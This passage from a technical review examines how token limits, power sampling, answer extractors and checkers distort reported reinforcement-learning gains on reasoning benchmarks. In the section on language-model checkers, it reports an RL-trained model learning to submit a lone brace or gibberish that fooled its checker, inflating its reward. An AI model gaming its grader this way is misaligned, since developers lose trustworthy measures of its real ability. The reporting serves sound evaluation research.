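On AIME, the 7B model gained 12.4 points from RL under the short limit and lost 0.9 under the long one. Shortening the limit lowered the starting model's score by 16.0 points and the trained model's by only 2.8, probably because of the limit used in training. A solution that ran past 8,192 tokens had no final answer to check and earned no reward, so training favoured solutions that ended in time. Testing at 8,192 tokens therefore reproduces the training conditions, just as testing with the training template does.

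The 12.4-point gain is a real improvement in efficiency. The model solves half of the AIME problems within 8,192 tokens instead of two-fifths, which matters to anyone who pays by the token or waits for the answer. But if a paper reported only the 8,192-token scores and concluded that RL had enabled the 7B model to solve more AIME problems, the first two columns would contradict it.

The 1.5B model, by contrast, keeps part of its AIME gain under the long limit. The gain shrinks from 12.8 to 7.6 points, so a shortage of tokens explains less than half of it. Outside these competitions, RL did raise the 7B model's scores under the long limit, by 6.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11.6 on a science and engineering subset of MMLU. But both tests are multiple-choice, and Lyu found that RL gains on such tests can come largely from formatting.

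Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that DeepScaleR, two distilled models, the Open-RS models and two models fine-tuned on written solutions lost accuracy when the limit was too short. Even a limit of 32,768 tokens cuts off some solutions, but raising it would probably recover little accuracy. Solutions that came near that limit were almost always wrong, and longer solutions were more often wrong even when the model had finished them.

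A short limit can also hide a gain, because RL often makes solutions longer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 3,248 tokens on AIME problems and its RL-trained version averaged 6,504. A limit of 3,000 tokens would cut off far more of the trained model's work. Even the paper's limit of 8,192 may lower the trained model's score somewhat, since its average is close to that limit. Developers can show both effects by reporting scores at two or three limits. This requires only one long run per solution, because the harness can cut the same text at any earlier point.

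### Power sampling

Low temperature makes the harness favour the likeliest next token. It does not make it favour the likeliest complete solution, and Karan and Du set out to do that instead. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw a whole solution x with probability

π(x) ∝ p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the probability the model gives the complete text and α is greater than 1. They found that α = 4 worked best.

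Power sampling and a lower temperature can have opposite effects. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has one continuation, with an overall probability of 0.4. Opening B has three, each with an overall probability of 0.2. Ordinary sampling chooses A 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the harness squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.4 and 0.6, and A's share falls to 31%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the complete texts, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A's share rises to 57%. If A is the correct solution, lowering the temperature lowers accuracy and power sampling raises it.

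Computing π(x) directly would require summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on each version's probability under the model and how likely the program was to write it. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The procedure uses no training or answer key.

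On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, while GRPO reached 78.5%. Low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by power sampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat the GRPO model by 57.3% to 53.7%, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling's widest margins over RL were on Phi-3.5-mini, but they are weak evidence that it can match RL done well, because GRPO had barely improved that model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

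The method also generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewriting attempts per block, B is the block length in tokens and T is the solution length in tokens (not the temperature). For N = 10, B = 192 and an average solution length of 679, the multiplier is 8.84. With the same N and B, it would be about 107 for an 8,192-token solution. Karan and Du point out that running the method on a set of problems takes roughly as much computation as generating the samples for one epoch of GRPO on a set of the same size. But power sampling needs this extra computation for every new question, even after RL training would have finished.

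Several groups have since reduced the computation this method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidate solutions in parallel and reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026, not the Karan and Du paper with a similar title) concentrate the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain. Rewriting from a random position usually changes only details, but correcting a wrong approach requires rewriting from the point where that approach began.

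Talwar and colleagues doubt that the power distribution itself improves reasoning. They argue that the samplers don't come close to it with a realistic amount of computation and instead just search for high-probability solutions. To test this, they drew 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and replaced them every 64 tokens with copies of the four most likely. With this crude selection, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. They also tried training the base model to match the power distribution closely, but it collapsed into very short answers because short texts have higher total probability, so a better approximation doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

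Sharpening the distribution also has a drawback when a user draws many answers and takes the most common one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that the samples can then vary too little and may share the same wrong answer.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* gives power sampling and RL the same limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, and power sampling looks much weaker there than in Karan and Du's results. On MATH-500, it added 2.4 to 3.5 points to ordinary sampling for three base models, and their RL-trained versions stayed roughly 10 points ahead. The gain is smaller partly because ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did not consistently improve on greedy decoding. It also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

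Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that their version outperforms RL-trained models on several benchmarks, including AIME 2026. In most settings, they find, it also beats drawing several answers and choosing among them when both methods use a similar number of tokens. Their sampler and most of their models differ from those in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The case so far that decoding alone can replace RL is fairly good for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 but weak for harder problems that need long solutions. Even on MATH-500, a fair comparison would let the RL-trained model use the same number of tokens.

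## How programs read answers, and how the choice of program changes the gain

Prompts, temperatures and token limits all change what a model writes, but the answer extractor runs only after the text is finished. An evaluator can therefore save the outputs, score them with two programs, and attribute any difference in score to the programs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such programs and report that extraction alone can shift a score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, and many papers report RL gains no larger than that.

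### Finding the answer in the text

The simplest extraction rules take the contents of the last box, the text after "Answer:", or the last number in the output. The table applies each rule to invented endings for the walking problem, where the walk takes 204 minutes, including 24 minutes in the coffee shop.

| End of the output | Last box | Text after "Answer:" | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walk takes `\boxed{204}` minutes. | 204 | nothing | 204 |
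| Answer: 204 | nothing | 204 | 204 |
| She needs 204 minutes, and she spends 24 of them on coffee. | nothing | nothing | 24 |
| The total is `\boxed{204}`. Next problem: what is 5 × 5? It is `\boxed{25}`. | 25 | nothing | 25 |
| The walk takes `\boxed{3 \text{ h } 24 \text{ min}}`. | 3 h 24 min | nothing | 24 |

All five endings are correct, but the box rule and the "Answer:" rule each accept only one of them, and the last-number rule accepts two. The last-number rule can also accept a solution that never reached an answer, such as one that hits the token limit just after "so the total can't be 204".

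Public code often chains several rules. For most free-form questions, the extractor that Alibaba publishes with Qwen2.5-Math looks for a fixed closing sentence, then for the last box, then for "the answer is", and takes the last number only if it finds none of these. The GSM8K extractor in the training library XTuner has a strict mode, which accepts only a number after four hash signs, and a flexible mode, which takes the last number. To save time, XTuner searches only the last 300 characters of the response, so a base model that writes another paragraph after its answer may lose credit for a correct solution.

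Because a missing answer normally counts as wrong,

accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers.

Suppose an extractor finds an answer in 60% of the starting model's outputs and 90% of the trained model's, and that for each model, 70% of the extracted answers are correct. The scores are 42% and 63%, and the whole 21-point gain comes from the higher extraction rate.

The same effect can make RL appear to lower accuracy. Lyu ran a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B and a model trained from it by RL, on 100 multiple-choice questions. His extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's outputs, 59 of them right, but in only 53 of the trained model's, 40 of them right. RL therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by 19 points, although the trained model was right slightly more often when the extractor found an answer (75.5% against 73.8%). On the same outputs, there was no change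 with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, because it found no box it could read from either model, and a gain of 5 points with another extractor.

It is safer to report both the share of outputs with an extractable answer and the accuracy among those answers. Accuracy among extracted answers can mislead on its own, because the outputs an extractor can read may come from easier questions. A model that answered only the questions it was likely to get right would score very high on this measure.

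### Deciding whether two answers are equal

Checkers usually normalise the extracted answer and the key before comparing them, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as dollar signs, spaces, a final full stop or the comma in 1,000. The simplest checkers then compare the two strings character by character. Others convert the strings into mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal, for instance by checking that their difference simplifies to zero.

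*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The answer key has the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is equal to it. On a question about an angle, the checker rejected 45° because the key was π/4.

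The model-hosting company Hugging Face built a checker, Math-Verify, to fix failures of this kind. The company's public leaderboard had required models to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and had shown them five examples. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the old program missed answers that models introduced in other words. It also could not parse intervals, matrices or "100%", and it rejected 0.333333 where the key had 1/3. Math-Verify accepts more phrasings and notations, and it compares numerical values as well as symbols.

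Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with the new checker. On 1,324 hard MATH problems, the average score rose by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled because the old checker couldn't extract boxed answers. So an extractor can also penalise a model for boxing its answers. If a starting model had copied the answer sentence from the examples and its RL-trained version had boxed its answers, the old leaderboard could have shown a large drop in score after RL.

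### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured the remaining errors in three popular checkers. They took questions from four mathematics training sets and one general-science set, and had GPT-4o label each response as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each checker's false-negative rate, the percentage of correct answers it rejected, on outputs from a 32B distilled model.

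| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8 | 14 | 11 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen-Math | 5 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| Math-Verify | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 53 |

Math-Verify is about as good as the older Qwen-Math checker on mathematics, but it rejects half of the correct science answers. The verl checker does worst, probably because it relies mainly on string matching. All three almost never accept a wrong answer, so their errors nearly always lower a score.

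These errors can shrink a gain. Huang and colleagues found that checkers reject correct answers more often when they come from stronger models, because those models solve complicated problems whose answers can be written in many forms. Suppose RL raises a model's true score from 40% to 60%, while the share of correct answers that the checker accepts falls from 95% to 92%. The reported scores are then 38.0% and 55.2%, and the gain is 17.2 points instead of 20. However, Huang and colleagues compared different models, not one model before and after RL, so it is uncertain whether these errors shrink or enlarge the gain in any particular paper.

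A rule-based checker could well inflate the reported gain when the starting model writes its answers in unusual ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that such a checker, scoring the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which puts the model's score 10.4 points too low. In one case the model had boxed 0.028672 and the key was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. Training that merely taught the model to leave answers as fractions would recover some of those points.

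*TinyV* (2025) finds that false negatives most often come from differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that in its audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

The configuration of a checker matters as much as which checker is used. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tests four configurations on up to 31,266 pairs of mathematically equal answers, all of which a perfect checker would accept. The four accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. When the answer was still inside its box, one of these two accepted it 8.0% of the time and the other 75.1%. A third checker, which compares cleaned-up strings, never accepted boxed answers, presumably because it is designed for answers that the harness has already taken out of the box. The pairs were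 deliberately varied rewrites, so these percentages don't estimate the error on a real benchmark, where most answers are short and conventional. But they do show that naming the checking library isn't enough to specify how a paper's models were scored.

More lenient rules can cause errors too, by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts any answer within 1 of the answer key when the key is 10,000 or more, so it marks 10,001 correct when the key is 10,000.

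### Language models as checkers

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule written for that case. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid in which Math-Verify checks each answer and a language model rechecks those that Math-Verify rejects. On the Skywork-OR1 questions, adding the best of their models cut the false-negative rate from about 12% to 2%, and 98% of the answers the hybrid accepted were correct.

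A language model can be a very poor judge when used alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that one rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones on the same 500 MATH-500 problems as above. These errors partly cancel, but the score is still 17.4 points too high.

Huang and colleagues also tried to fool model-based checkers by submitting non-answers to 471 problems. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted meaningless symbols, such as a lone opening brace, 44.4% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 0.4% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is the same size, accepted them 18.9% of the time, so size does not reliably protect a checker. The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, were the hardest to fool.

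An RL-trained model can find these weaknesses by itself. Huang and colleagues rewarded a model using a checker they had fine-tuned, and this worked for about 450 training iterations. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the model had learned to submit a single brace or long gibberish. Before the collapse, the best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from training with Math-Verify alone. A hybrid with an off-the-shelf checker reached 57.3%, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment.

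Researchers can mismeasure a gain if they score the finished model with the same judge that rewarded it during training. That judge's scores would have shown a very large improvement just as the model stopped solving problems. Gupta and Joshi sensibly ask that papers identify the evaluation grader separately from the training grader.

### Reading the same outputs twice

The gain identity implies that an extractor's error rate alone does not determine how much of a gain it produced. *Same Answer, New Box*, a single-author preprint by Lyu from October 2026, measures the extractor's contribution directly. Lyu generated and stored outputs from released base models and from versions of them that other groups had trained with RL. He then scored each output with extractors copied from public repositories and again with one fixed extractor of his own.

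The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, then for one after "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". It takes the last match of the first kind it finds. If it finds none, the answer counts as wrong, whichever model wrote it. The share of a reported gain that comes from format is then

format share = (reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor) / reported gain.

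To pool many results, Lyu adds up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, so a tiny gain with an erratic ratio carries little weight.

Lyu's main result covers four pairs of 7B models from the SimpleRL project, which trains base models directly by RL on mathematics. The benchmarks are MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, with 500 questions from each. Each model answered under two prompts, one asking for a boxed letter and one with no added format request, using greedy decoding and at most 2,048 new tokens. Lyu kept only the 46 comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clearly positive gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both models.

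Across those 46 comparisons, the mean gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%. Among the outputs that the fixed extractor could read, from these and two other pairs, 58.3% of the RL models' outputs contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. Training rewards boxed answers, so a shift in this direction is unsurprising.

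Selecting comparisons with a positive gain might exaggerate the share slightly. It falls to 75% when Lyu includes every readable comparison with a non-zero gain. The share is 79% with the prompt that asks for a box and 86% with the plain prompt.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor himself and checked it against readings by Anthropic's Claude models. Two models read 2,720 of the responses without knowing the correct answer or which model had written the response, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on these readings, the format share was 77%. The readings agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found a letter. Where it had found nothing, the Claude models often found an answer, and that answer was right more often for the RL models (52%) than for the base models (39%). The fixed extractor therefore seems to undercount the real gain a little. By the criteria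 Lyu had set in advance, the check could not establish whether the two methods agree, but format accounts for most of the gain under both.

### One set of outputs, several gains

The choice of public extractor matters enormously. The table adds three public extractors to the two gains already given for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, all computed from the same stored outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
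|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | 30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clearly stated letter | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then other places in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals, from OpenAI | A line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The Qwen2.5-Math extractor scores the base model at 87.0%, against 78.4% under the fixed extractor, because it also picks up options written out on their own line. Its gain of 1.0 points is probably the closest to the true gain here. The Claude readers scored both models at 90.0%, but they were given only 80 of these 500 questions, and a sample that small could easily miss a gain of a few points.

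The 1.0-point gain depends on a short extra step in the Qwen2.5-Math repository. If the extraction function returns no letter, the surrounding evaluation loop searches the text for one. Someone who copied the function but overlooked this step would report a gain of 12.8 points.

Simple-evals reports a loss because its own prompt specifies an "Answer:" line, Lyu's prompts don't, and the RL models mostly put their answers in boxes. It gave the RL model exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 readable comparisons it scored outside mathematics. This is an unfair use of simple-evals, but the disagreement remains when its extractors are left out. Across all 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the median gap between the largest and smallest reported gain is 15.1 points with the simple-evals extractors and 9.6 without them.

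On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, almost none of the gain is format gain. Both benchmarks use free-form mathematics, the usual test of RLVR, and 96% to 97% of the readable outputs contain a box for base and RL models alike. The mean gain is 9.7 points with the extractors that read boxes and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor understates the gain at 7.6 points. These results count against the idea that format explains RLVR gains in general, though they come only from Qwen pairs, whose base models already box their mathematics answers.

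Lyu cannot say whether the format gain comes from multiple-choice questions or from subjects outside the training domain. His mathematical multiple-choice tests could in principle separate the two, but they provide only 10 usable comparisons, and the share in them ranges from 20% to 72% depending on which comparisons he includes.

### How far the 82% reaches

All four pairs come from one series of releases and use three base models. The three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the pooled gain, so the result provides very little evidence about Mistral, the only other model family included. Lyu looked for more pairs, but twelve candidates failed his requirement that RL start directly from a public base model. No person has read the responses, because Lyu set aside 120 for a human check but has not run it.

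A more serious limitation is that Lyu applied the extractors to benchmarks their repositories don't use them for. The two that read only boxes supply 89% of the pooled gain, and both come from code for other tasks. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which reads more of the text, has a format share of 56%. This falls to 38% in the one comparison where it scores MMLU, which its repository also uses it for. The 82% therefore describes the effect of using a box-reading extractor on multiple-choice questions, an easy mistake that a given paper may not have made.

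Subtracting 82% from a published gain would be wrong. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, a gain of 18.6 points. On Lyu's own outputs from the same model before and after RL, with the prompt that asks for a box, the box-reading extractor gives a gain of 31.8 points, the fixed extractor a gain of 3.8, and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor a loss of 12.2. None of these matches the published gain. Separating the extractor's share of that gain would require outputs generated with SimpleRL-Zoo's own prompt and sampling settings.

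The prompt can also change the share. In a pilot on the same pair and benchmark, Lyu replaced the default system message with his own request for a boxed letter, and the share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the two main prompts. The extraction-rate formula explains the difference. The fixed extractor could read 54.8% of the base model's outputs, and 55.8% of those answers were right. For the RL model, it could read 75.8%, and 56.7% of those were right. Multiplying the two rates gives scores of 30.6% and 43.0%, a gain of 12.4 points. If RL had changed only the extraction rate, the gain would still have been 11.7 points. The base model's output often had no answer anywhere that the fixed extractor could read, so the RL model scored higher mostly because it gave a readable answer more often. Lyu does not count that as format gain, and a user would certainly value it, but it is not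 better reasoning about the questions.

The clearest counterexample is Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, another RL recipe. Its format share is 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had said beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would restrict his main result to models of 7B and below. When asked to box its answer, the 32B base model did so in 99.2% of its outputs, so an extractor that looks for boxes could miss few answers.

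The 2.1% is harder to interpret than it looks, however. Seven of the pair's nine comparisons use the plain prompt, under which the DAPO model boxes only 14.8% of its answers and the base model almost none. The MATH extractor's gains of about 10 to 12 points under this prompt therefore come from a small minority of the outputs. The fixed extractor reads most outputs and happens to give gains of similar size, but from a different set of answers. This single pair also differs from the others in size, recipe and developer, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

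### What to report

A format gain could be present in many published results. Lyu examined 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics and code. For 13 sets, the developers extracted the answers from generated text. For one, the MMLU results of Tulu 3, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, which involves no extraction and so cannot produce a format gain. They did not explain how they scored the other three. Lyu did not choose the 18 releases systematically, and the count does not measure the size of any format gain.

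He recommends three reporting practices, none of which requires repeating the RL training. Papers should name the extractor behind every number. They should probably also give its version and exactly how it was run, since one overlooked step in the Qwen2.5-Math code had an 11.8-point effect.

Papers should also report how often the extractor returns an answer from the starting model's outputs, which developers can measure before training. On the multiple-choice outputs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the MATH extractor returns an answer 32% of the time and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor 93%. A rate of 32% is a warning that the baseline score is far too low. In Lyu's data, higher extraction rates go with smaller format shares, but this pattern is based on only seven combinations of model and extractor and depends heavily on the Qwen2.5-Math extractor.

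Finally, developers should score the same outputs again with a second extractor that finds both models' stated answers wherever they appear. Of the three practices, only this one measures the format gain itself. It takes no GPU time, but developers have to keep the outputs, and outsiders can repeat it only if the developers publish them.

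## How reinforcement learning changes the way answers are written

Scoring the same outputs with two extractors measures the size of a format gain but doesn't explain it. RL probably moves answers to where extractors search for them because the reward in most RLVR runs requires an answer to be both correct and extractable.

### Why models learn the format first

Let s be the probability that a model solves a problem, and f the probability that it then puts the answer where the reward program looks. If the two are independent, the expected reward is s × f. For equally small increases in the log-odds of each,

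effect of better formatting / effect of better solving = (1 − f) / (1 − s).

Suppose a model solves 70% of problems but formats only 16% of its answers correctly. The ratio is 0.84/0.30, so a small improvement in formatting raises the expected reward 2.8 times as much as an equal improvement in solving. Once the model formats 99% of its answers correctly, the ratio is 1/30, and nearly all further reward has to come from solving more problems.

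The formula probably understates how quickly a model learns the format. The same few tokens open the answer box in every solution, so every rewarded solution in a batch makes them more likely, whereas a reasoning step that helps solve one problem may not help with the next.

Experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that in its first 15 steps, RL mainly teaches answer formatting, whether the reward depends on the true answer or on format. The model can also learn this formatting without RL. Repeated fine-tuning on its own correctly formatted outputs gave about the same formatting rate and MATH-500 score as RL with a format reward.

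### Rewarding the format alone

Shao and colleagues tested whether format explains the whole gain from RLVR by rewarding format alone. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 for any response with something inside a box, whether or not the answer was correct. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward was for correct answers. Chandak and colleagues dispute the baseline for both gains. On AIME 2024, the format reward added 10.3 points and the reward for correct answers added 15.3.

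The MATH-500 figures come from the version of 12 June 2025. In an earlier version, Shao and colleagues reported gains of 16.4 points from the format reward and 28.8 from the true reward, so the revision lowered the format reward's share of the true-reward gain from 57% to 47%. The abstract of the February 2026 revision still gives 29.1 points for the true reward but no longer gives a figure for the format reward.

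Making more answers readable to the scoring program could account for almost all of the 13.8 points that the format reward added. Before training, the program could read an answer in 78.9% of the model's responses under this prompt, and 62.6% of those answers were right, so making every response readable at the same accuracy would add 13.2 points. But random rewards, which do nothing to favour boxed answers, raised the score even more, so some of the format reward's gain may also have come from other changes, such as more frequent use of Python.

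The same figures limit how much of the 29.1-point true-reward gain could come from readability. Even if every unread response had contained a correct answer, reading them would have added only 21.1 points. At least 8 points must therefore have another source, unless the program also misread many of the answers it did find.

Shao and colleagues found that the format reward helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models but produced no similar gain in at least one model from another family. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, none of the substitute rewards added more than 4.5 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and the true reward added clearly more.

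Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran a similar control. They mainly found that RL on a single mathematics problem, sampled repeatedly, can greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This gain could come from the model learning to box its answers, which one problem is enough to teach, so they repeated the training with a reward for format alone. That recovered most of the gain, as Lyu notes, but the true reward on the same problem still did better, by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on average across their benchmarks.

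Format probably doesn't explain the rest of the gain. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the true reward on about 1,200 problems, its formatting became perfect, but it scored about the same on the tests as the model trained on one problem. The size of the remaining gain is less certain because the format-only runs were more sensitive to the entropy term, a training setting that encourages varied outputs. Better tuning of those runs might have closed some of the gap.

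### Strict and lenient gains on GSM8K

A format reward shows what training on format can achieve, but not how much of an ordinary RLVR gain comes from format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this directly in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained four small instruction-tuned models on 7,377 GSM8K problems for 100 steps. They prompted the models to put the final answer after four hash signs, and the reward required it there.

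They tested each model on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems before and after training, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and scored each response in three ways. Strict scoring takes the first number after the hash signs. Lenient scoring does the same but uses the last number in the response if there is no such number. Math-Verify searches the whole response for an answer. The table gives scores in percent and gains in points.

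| Model | Strict score before RL | Strict score after RL | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Math-Verify gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Chang and colleagues split each strict gain with a version of the gain identity that uses the lenient score in place of the true one:

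strict gain = (lenient − strict score before RL) − (lenient − strict score after RL) + lenient gain.

Before training, the smallest model's lenient score was 70.7%, which is 59.7 points above its strict score. After training, the two scores were equal. Closing the gap accounts for 59.7 points of the strict gain, or 93%, and a higher lenient score accounts for the other 4.6 points. The 93% share is somewhat larger than the 82% format share that Lyu found on multiple-choice tests. As Chang and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that formatting caused any particular part of the gain.

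The first three models keep a gain of about 4 points under Math-Verify, and the 95% intervals exclude zero. OLMo-2 gained between 3.5 and 4.4 points in all three training runs. These gains seem real, but they vary with the settings. With two other prompts, SmolLM2 gained only 0.9 and 1.5 points, and the intervals included zero. With greedy decoding, OLMo-2 gained between 1.7 and 3.0 points, so part of its roughly 4-point gain may come from RL making the model less random.

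Chang and colleagues also tested the models on 500 new arithmetic problems that they wrote, with two to four operations each. Under Math-Verify, the smallest model rose only from 98.0% to 98.4% after RL. Under strict scoring, it rose from 11.4% to 98.4%, which makes it look as if RL had taught it arithmetic.

Taking many samples doesn't always remove the problem. With 256 samples per GSM8K problem, strict scoring gives 49 problems that only the RL-trained model solved and 5 that only the starting model solved, which strongly favours RL. Under Math-Verify, the counts are 3 and 10, a difference that could be due to chance. The starting model solved some problems but never put the right answer after the hash signs in 256 attempts.

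### Changing the prompt, the reward or the marker

Rewording the prompt achieved much of what RL did under strict scoring. It raised the smallest model's strict score before RL from 11.1% to 54.4%, while the lenient score stayed at 70.7%. The strict gain from RL shrank from 64.3 to 20.1 points. With one worked example in the prompt, the gain was 16.8 points.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers even without the hash signs. Averaged over three training runs, the smallest model's strict gain fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points, with individual runs ranging from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9. SmolLM2's average gain of 31.2 points became a loss of 0.8. This is good evidence that most of the strict gain depends on rewarding the hash signs. The models may still have improved at mathematics, because strict scoring can't detect an improvement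 in answers that lack the hash signs.

When the prompt requested a box and the reward required one, the smallest model gained 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 when the required marker was hash signs. It ended at about 76% on the validation problems with either marker, but it started at 69% with boxes and only 7% with hash signs. In two more pairs of runs, switching to boxes also reduced the gain by about 90%. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with either marker, because it rarely gave a readable answer with either one before training.

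A format gain therefore depends more on how reliably the starting model already uses the answer marker than on the marker itself. When Chang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with boxed answers, its strict and lenient scores differed by only 0.2 points before training. Three runs gave strict gains of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points, and lenient gains of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. The format gain had almost disappeared, but so had most of the reported improvement.

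This suggests looking for reasoning gains on benchmarks where the starting model already follows the format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) does this for a model trained first on written solutions and then by RL. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 55% in the first stage and to 65% in the second. The paper attributes part of that rise to format, because the starting model largely ignored the requested template. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 83%, and its score was about 82% after the first stage and 88% after RL.

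The GSM8K result is fairly good evidence that RL produced a small real gain. An extraction rate would make the evidence stronger, because the starting score was 83%, and some of the 17% of responses marked wrong may contain correct answers that the extractor missed.

### What human readers found

Lenient scoring and Math-Verify are programs too, and either can give credit for a number that the model didn't offer as its final answer. Chang and colleagues therefore asked people to read 625 responses. Two annotators first recorded which answer, if any, each response settled on, without seeing the answer key or knowing which model wrote the response. They then judged the recorded answer against the key. A third person reviewed their disagreements, but some responses remained unresolved.

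The human estimates below are ranges because an unresolved response could count as right or wrong. The 95% intervals also allow for sampling error. The last row covers models trained on GSM8K with hash signs and tested on MATH-500. All figures are in points.

| Model and benchmark | Strict gain | Human estimate of the gain | 95% interval for the human gain | 95% interval for strict gain minus human gain |
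|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 | 33.9 to 91.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 | 7.1 to 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 | 2.3 to 41.9 |

The intervals are wide partly because the samples were small. Chang and colleagues grouped the responses by which scoring programs had marked them correct and drew at most 30 from each group on GSM8K and 20 on MATH-500, so 20 or 30 readings may represent a group of several hundred responses. They also chose a conservative method that bounds the error in all the groups at once, which widens the intervals further.

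The human readings firmly support the conclusion that strict scoring exaggerates the gain in all three cases. For the smallest model, it does so by at least 33.9 points, more than half the strict gain. The readings don't establish whether the models give more correct answers after RL, because every interval for the human gain includes zero. On GSM8K, the lenient and Math-Verify gains both fall within the intervals for the human gain. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that either program scores individual responses correctly.

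### Which internal features RL strengthens

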